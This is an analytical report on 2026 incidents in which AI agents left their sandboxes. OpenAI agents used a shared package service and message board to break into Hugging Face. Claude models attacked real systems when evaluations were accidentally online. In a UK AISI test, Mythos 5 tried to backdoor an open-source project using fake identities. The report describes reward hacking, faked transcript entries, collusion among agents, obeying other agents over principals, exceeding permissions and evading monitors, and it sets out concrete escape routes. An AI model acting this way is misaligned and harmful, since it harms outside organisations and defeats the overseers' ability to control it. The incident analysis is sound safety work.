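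METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or approval, and plausibly had a motive to do so. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

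The word "motive" could mislead. 80,000 Hours describes agents pursuing "their own independent goals", but most of METR's evidence is of agents that cheated or overstepped to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This difference in goals matters for predicting what a rogue deployment would do, though an agent might start one just to meet a deadline.

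METR thinks regular assessments of whole companies are a more promising way to detect misalignment than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale. Mythos Preview is a good example of why, because Anthropic had already used the model internally for six weeks when it published the system card.

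## The OpenAI agents that left their sandbox and entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Like most of the agents in METR's May report, they were trying to do well on a hard task, but they worked together and on a much larger scale.

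The task came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. Each exercise names a known software flaw that the agent must exploit to obtain a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it left out the safeguards that customers' versions have, such as classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

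### One permitted service

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, each in its own container with no direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, so OpenAI ran a package service called Artifactory inside its research network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet, and the agents downloaded them from Artifactory using one shared login. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some other research tasks also allowed web browsing through a second, centrally controlled service.

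The ExploitGym agents had only a disposable container, a practice target and one internal service, which was a fairly strict design by the standards of Claude Code and Cowork.

### From a message board to a break-in

The trouble began in training, which used the same kind of environment. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the files, but the attempt left a file of its own on the service. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without hacking the service because the shared login let agents write to it as well as read from it.

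By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to an agent scanning the internal network. They traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to leave messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity continued for another week, until it crashed the service on 4 July.

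Staff then found an administrator account that no person had created. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new tasks and blocked the flaws they had found. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents got back onto the internet through a new flaw and started a new message board.

On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.

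The break-in started on 11 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Many of the most active agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

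OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert finally led staff to stop the tests. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

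### Why the limits failed

The block on direct internet access worked when the agent tested it on 9 July. The agents got out through the one exception, a package service they were allowed to contact. That service could reach the whole internet, and it acted on their requests. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with the package service in place of the compiler.

Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from the leak in Claude Cowork, that permission to contact a service is permission to use everything it can do. The OpenAI case extends that lesson to agents that can find zero-days, which may also gain whatever a service could do once broken into. To estimate such an agent's blast radius, a developer has to assume that it controls every service it can reach, and then include everything those services can reach. For the ExploitGym agents, that included the internet from the start.

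OpenAI had also assumed that separate runs would stay separate. Suppose an escape takes four discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A lone agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of making all four. With 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that any of them escapes is about 1 in 100,000. But if the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all four is over 99.9%. This example is simplified, but it shows how a message board can make a very unlikely escape almost certain.

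Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. Normally an agent can't learn how a scoring program works, because its run ends when it submits an answer. So some agents near the end of their runs left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer started. Others tried to crash their own practice targets to see what would replace those targets. One coordinating agent asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

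The last assumption was that a warning would stop the work. OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in: the internal team's observations in late May, the alert on 27 June and the crash on 4 July. Staff traced the June alert correctly within the day but, judging by OpenAI's later remedies, lacked a clear rule about when to stop. Hacking tests also tend to set off alarms when they are going well, which probably made the alert look routine.

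In July, OpenAI stopped for only two days. The staff who rebuilt the service treated the problem as a software flaw, and the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the message board was. The staff fixed the flaw they had found, but agents that had already learned to look for such flaws found another.

### How training rewarded cheating

Goal alignment had failed as well, mainly through reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. But the program can score only what it measures, so if nobody notices a trick that raises the score without completing the task, training strengthens it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead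 of finishing the race.

OpenAI found more elaborate cases in the training that produced the research model. One agent had to recreate a program by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a site that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly and also scored well. OpenAI later reviewed one of these training runs and found that such probing became more common as the run went on.

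Some of the training also took place while agents could get around the network block through the package service. Doing so let them obtain files they needed, and training rewarded them when that helped. A sandbox used in training therefore affects a model's goals as well as its access, because a model rewarded for getting around the limits learns to look for ways to do it. The simple model of expected harm treated the chance of an attempt and the chance that the limits fail as separate, but here a failure of the limits in May probably made attempts more likely in July.

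### Impossible tasks and a scorer that didn't exist

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than customers can buy.

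Many of these tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's makers estimate 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Only 22% had never been solved, so if the estimate is right, models had probably got some of their earlier correct answers in some other way.

Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They kept going because ExploitGym's published description led them to expect a scorer that would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, describes the attack largely as an attempt to steal answers.

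OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks, so the break-in gained them nothing. They were pursuing a reward they had inferred from a research paper, which shows the risk of predicting an agent's behaviour from the actual reward.

### Aims taken from other agents

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that it had permission to attack only its practice target, not a real company, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI thinks they carried this habit over to the board, where nobody had authority to give orders.

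Some agents refused to take part. One vetoed another agent's plan to send a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, because the email would have gone out through the hijacked Modal application and the vetoing agent considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

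The agents collected credentials and access that they had no immediate use for, because these might help the group later. They don't seem to have sought power for its own sake, but someone who saw only their actions might have struggled to tell them from agents with a much worse aim.

### What METR and Redwood could establish

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board.

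In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had faked entries to show one command when it had run another. All the fakes they found were small tests, and the agents were preparing to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the same technique would also mislead a person reading the transcript, so an inquiry based on transcripts could have missed more convincing fakes.

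The inquiry had other limits:

- OpenAI set its dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and remedies.
- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although it was one of the two models under investigation.
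- They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it depends on a model's classification of what other models wrote, and the investigators say they had no time to check the categories closely. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the prompt, saying that it told the agents to use the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise.

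### A hundredfold drop without retraining

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It then gave the model the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from one of its products. This could reduce the rate of attacks more than 100-fold without retraining the model or tightening the sandbox.

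OpenAI calls this result preliminary and has published few details. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. The phrase "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average. OpenAI tested the prompt and harness together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the prompt, which in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

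If the figure is right, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. That is encouraging for customers, who get the product version, but it is a problem for testing. A model that behaves a hundred times better with one prompt than with another could pass every test that uses the better prompt, and its developers would learn little about how it behaves without that prompt. This resembles the cue-dependent model that Santos-Grueiro described, except that the cue is an instruction to behave well rather than a sign of being tested.

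A 100-fold drop might not have prevented the break-in either. It would have left seven of the 700 agents in the attack, and they would have found it much harder to pool their discoveries. Perhaps no message board would have formed. But one agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so a few determined agents might have been enough. The agents were also told to use only the intended flaw, and many treated that instruction as an obstacle to get around. The product's instructions may work better because they concern conduct, not how to pass the test, though OpenAI's results don't show this directly.

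### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

OpenAI first responded by restricting access. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, moved all tasks in the affected research environment into virtual machines and initially cut off their outbound connections. It later removed the package service from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model. High-risk tasks now sit behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

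To better align its models' goals, OpenAI is changing what it rewards in training. New graders score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks even when they find exposed credentials. These changes closely match the causes of the incident, but OpenAI has so far published little evidence that they work.

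The company also expanded its monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning, which had not covered the ExploitGym runs. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run, because the alarm was real. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor knowing what these agents had done, and the next agents may behave differently.

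OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a test that needs 1,000 processors now needs about 200 more. OpenAI attributed some of these measures to its forthcoming Astra model, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, so the incident was not the only reason for them.

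Despite the new limits, agents again reached the internet in September from a sandbox that was supposed to prevent it, and OpenAI paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5–10% of its computing from training to safety (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Chen described the earlier break-outs as one cluster, involving the same few models and test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped, but the September escape makes that explanation less reassuring.

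By October, OpenAI had built an offline environment for training and testing, and set its strongest models to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a red team to find these than for an agent in training to. Thezvi welcomed the pause but doubts that OpenAI can meet the challenges ahead while it treats them as a practical engineering problem.

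### Which single change would have prevented the harm?

Stopping the run on 27 June would have been the easiest change, but this alone might only have delayed the break-in. When OpenAI did stop in July, the agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. Staff would have had to keep the run stopped until they understood why agents were attacking the package service.

Removing the unsolved tasks would have removed most of the motive, but models had solved 7% of the discussed tasks before, and the model had already learned in training to probe its surroundings. OpenAI also says it can't ensure that all its training tasks are solvable, so some agents will always meet an impossible one.

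The strongest candidate is a different package service. If each container had held its own read-only copy of the software, with no connection to anything else, the agents would have had nowhere to leave messages and no service through which to reach the internet. They could still have installed most of what they needed. The network controls refused a direct connection on 9 July, so this change would probably have prevented the July break-in whatever the agents wanted.

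It is also the change that looks best in hindsight. Before May, OpenAI regarded the package service as a safety measure because it kept agents away from the public internet. Rewarding agents for reporting a broken task would have been less certain to work, but it wouldn't have required anyone to guess which part of the sandbox would fail.

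## Four Claude evaluations left connected to the internet by mistake

In four of Anthropic's security exercises in 2026, a mistake in the set-up left Claude models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a flaw before they could reach it. The Anthropic incidents show more directly how well a model's alignment restrains it when the barrier around it is missing.

All four evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside firm that builds security tests. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine, and the goal was to find a hidden string. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access but didn't limit where it could look for the string. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

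The models had their usual safety training but, like OpenAI's agents, ran without the classifiers that public products use to block hacking. During the exercises, they had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data. Anthropic had therefore protected itself fairly well, but it relied mostly on one network configuration to protect everyone else.

### The search for incidents

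Anthropic began searching its evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic could contact only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

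This search relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch, which contained a fourth incident from January, while collecting transcripts for METR in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

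Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when a barrier is missing, because the total includes every run that might have had a connection. Anthropic hasn't said how many of those runs gave Claude a reason to use it.

### What the models did

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outside system and read one person's data | It used up its computing budget |
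| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into one outside system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
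| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist | It published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |

The models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. None of them hid evidence, worked with other agents or pursued anything beyond the exercise. Three of the four had run out of ways to solve the exercise as intended. Opus 4.7, for example, took about 1,800 actions against the proper target before it looked elsewhere. Impossible tasks had a similar effect on OpenAI's agents.

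In July, Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 incident the most harmful. It is now most concerned about Mythos 5, which spent most of its session trying to register an account with the public package registry and at one point tried to get money to pay for a phone number it needed. The harm was limited largely by luck. The registry removed the package in under an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

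### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment in these incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Opus 4.7 was mainly reckless. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the site was reachable. Anthropic's researchers later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission. When they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

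Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then concluded that the internet it had reached was fake. It took even the correct year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

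The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, examined the question more carefully. It ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning before wrongly concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

To measure this bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the two models the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so about only 1%. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was weighing the question.

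These comparisons probably exaggerate the bias. The fresh copies were asked about the issue directly, while the original models had to raise it without being asked. The originals also had good reason to expect a simulation, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access.

That reason should have weakened as the evidence grew, though. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new clue is twice as likely to appear on the real one. After ten independent clues, the real internet is about ten times as likely. (The clues count for less if an extremely good simulation would produce all of them, which is roughly what the internal model believed.)

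Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it chose its plan, it did so in up to 88% of its answers. The rate had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. The model admitted possible harm more often in what it thought was a private note, at 27% compared with 13%.

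This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for interpreting its internal activity suggested hidden doubts at 19% of the points where it called its surroundings simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Rerunning the models with altered evidence

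Anthropic used resampling to find out what might have stopped the models. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times. This method is less reliable than a fresh run, because the model's earlier actions stay in the transcript and another Claude model simulates the systems it contacts.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Share of reruns in which it carried on |
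|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added strong hints that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that it was real | 0% |
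| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the company was real | 0% |

The rows for different models aren't comparable, because "carrying on" ranges from viewing a public page to continuing an attack. But each model had its own weak point. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof of this didn't change its behavior, whereas learning that it lacked permission did.

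The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. With the hints, it said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to act. Only the plain statement stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when an instruction to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the same instruction came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent actions outweigh what it has been told. An instruction at the start might work better than these figures suggest, because the model would read it before it had a harmful plan to continue.

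The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 90% within 400. If its decisions are closely linked, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

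Letting the model quit made a much bigger difference. In another set of reruns, the instructions let the internal model end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It ended every run within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, and a working exit command might well have prevented its break-in.

### Recreating the incidents in a simulation

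Anthropic also built simulated exercises to compare models from a fresh start. In one, a model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted targets. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another set of tasks, unrelated to hacking, the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

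| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but on the capture-the-flag task they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That looks more like recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. Progress is clearer on the sandbox tasks. Mythos 5 wasn't the worst model on those, although Anthropic describes it as the most likely to try to leave the sandbox.

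Anthropic urges caution about the exact rates. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work would create such conditions. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Attacking a make-believe company harms nobody, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a make-believe company from a real one. Still, the test can't show how a model would treat a company it believed was real.

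Such tests may be harder to interpret with newer models. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks open to reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

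### The alignment training that Mythos 5 lacked

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on a few tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. In one kind of task, the researchers made an ordinary task impossible and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. They had little evidence at the time that such training helped, and some weak evidence that it made the model lazy. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

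A later experiment supports this view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. A grader scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. The copy averaged about 5.2 before the further training and 2.8 after it, while the released model averaged 4.1.

Because both later models came from the same midway copy, this is better evidence than a comparison of separately trained models. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the alignment tasks, since training had also penalised the released version for asking the user unnecessary questions, which could have discouraged it from checking what it was allowed to do. The experiment also measures reasoning, and better reasoning scores don't guarantee better conduct. Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6 on the same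 scale but still did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the bias. Many training tasks really are simulations, which plausibly contributed. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. It was right that the card was fake, but it had no permission to use it either way. These excuses became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently.

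### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems they attacked were simulated. The newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

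By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of the incidents. In the full assessment, which followed on 9 September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

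Anthropic had some excuse for the first report's conclusion, because it published the report a week after starting its search, and waiting for the resampling experiments would have delayed the disclosure. But the report already contained evidence against that conclusion. It said that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real system, and that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. A company has an interest in describing its model's misconduct as a set-up error, so outsiders should probably give such early explanations less weight than the facts reported with them.

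### The changes of 31 August

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It added a classifier that blocks an action if the model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes, and suspended higher-risk training tasks for several weeks while it built similar protection for them.

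Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of rules. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and they should confirm this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision, and check that each exercise has a solution. They should state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.

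Boundaries should also be written as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as fake.

Anthropic then tested how its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have ended each session near the start. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise.

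Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem because it never sees Claude's explanations. The search of 481 million transcripts may have had the same problem, since Claude reviewed the suspicious ones and could have accepted similar reasoning.

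### Isolation and good behaviour compared

Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is hard to dispute because the models used an open connection and never had to break out. Isolation is less certain to prevent incidents in future exercises, because a blocked model may try to break out. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of the simulated tasks that required doing so.

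Anthropic also says Claude should behave well when isolation fails, and these cases show why that matters. The earliest incident was in January, but nobody found the problem until July, and during those months outsiders had no protection except the models' own restraint. A missing barrier looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or an agent goes through it, and a single wrong setting can affect every run that uses the same environment.

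A rough calculation suggests that checking connections would have helped more than switching models. If 1% of such exercises are accidentally online, Mythos 5 would do severe harm in 0.82% of all exercises at its simulated rate of 82%. Replacing it with Mythos 5.1, whose simulated rate is 33%, would cut this to 0.33%. Keeping Mythos 5 but checking connections well enough to reduce the mistakes tenfold would cut it to 0.082%. The simulated rates may be far from the real ones, but checking a connection takes much less work than retraining a model, and it works for every model. Isolation was clearly the first thing to fix for exercises that don't need the internet, but it can't replace alignment for agents whose work requires them to be online.

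Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Its *Updates* page listed no findings by 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement.

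How much METR will be able to publish is also uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that the redactions affected the evidence for them.

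## The UK test that gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, which agents in Anthropic's four evaluations had been given by mistake. UK AISI had also switched off or left out most other safeguards, so the models' own restraint was the main protection for people outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to try to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

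### Why the testers left the connection open

The institute measured how well seven models could hack by setting them challenges on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A human attacker would have internet access, so a model tested without it might look less dangerous than it is. The agents also needed the internet to download tools.

For similar reasons, the institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* adds that no monitor watched the runs as they happened, and that the prompts didn't tell agents to avoid the open internet or refrain from deceiving people. The institute hadn't been sure that models with alignment training needed these instructions. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved.

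Each agent ran in a virtual machine, and that limit did hold. None tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems, but the virtual machines protected only the institute.

The institute stresses that the public can't use models in this configuration. Members of Project Glasswing have a version closer to the one tested, because their Mythos 5 also lacks the cyber classifiers.

### What Mythos 5 did to a real project

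In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, chose one unrelated to the test, and submitted a malicious change to its code. It then researched the people who ran the project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The Hacker News' *Claude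 Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. Anthropic later called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a similar way, but on a message board inside the company's network.

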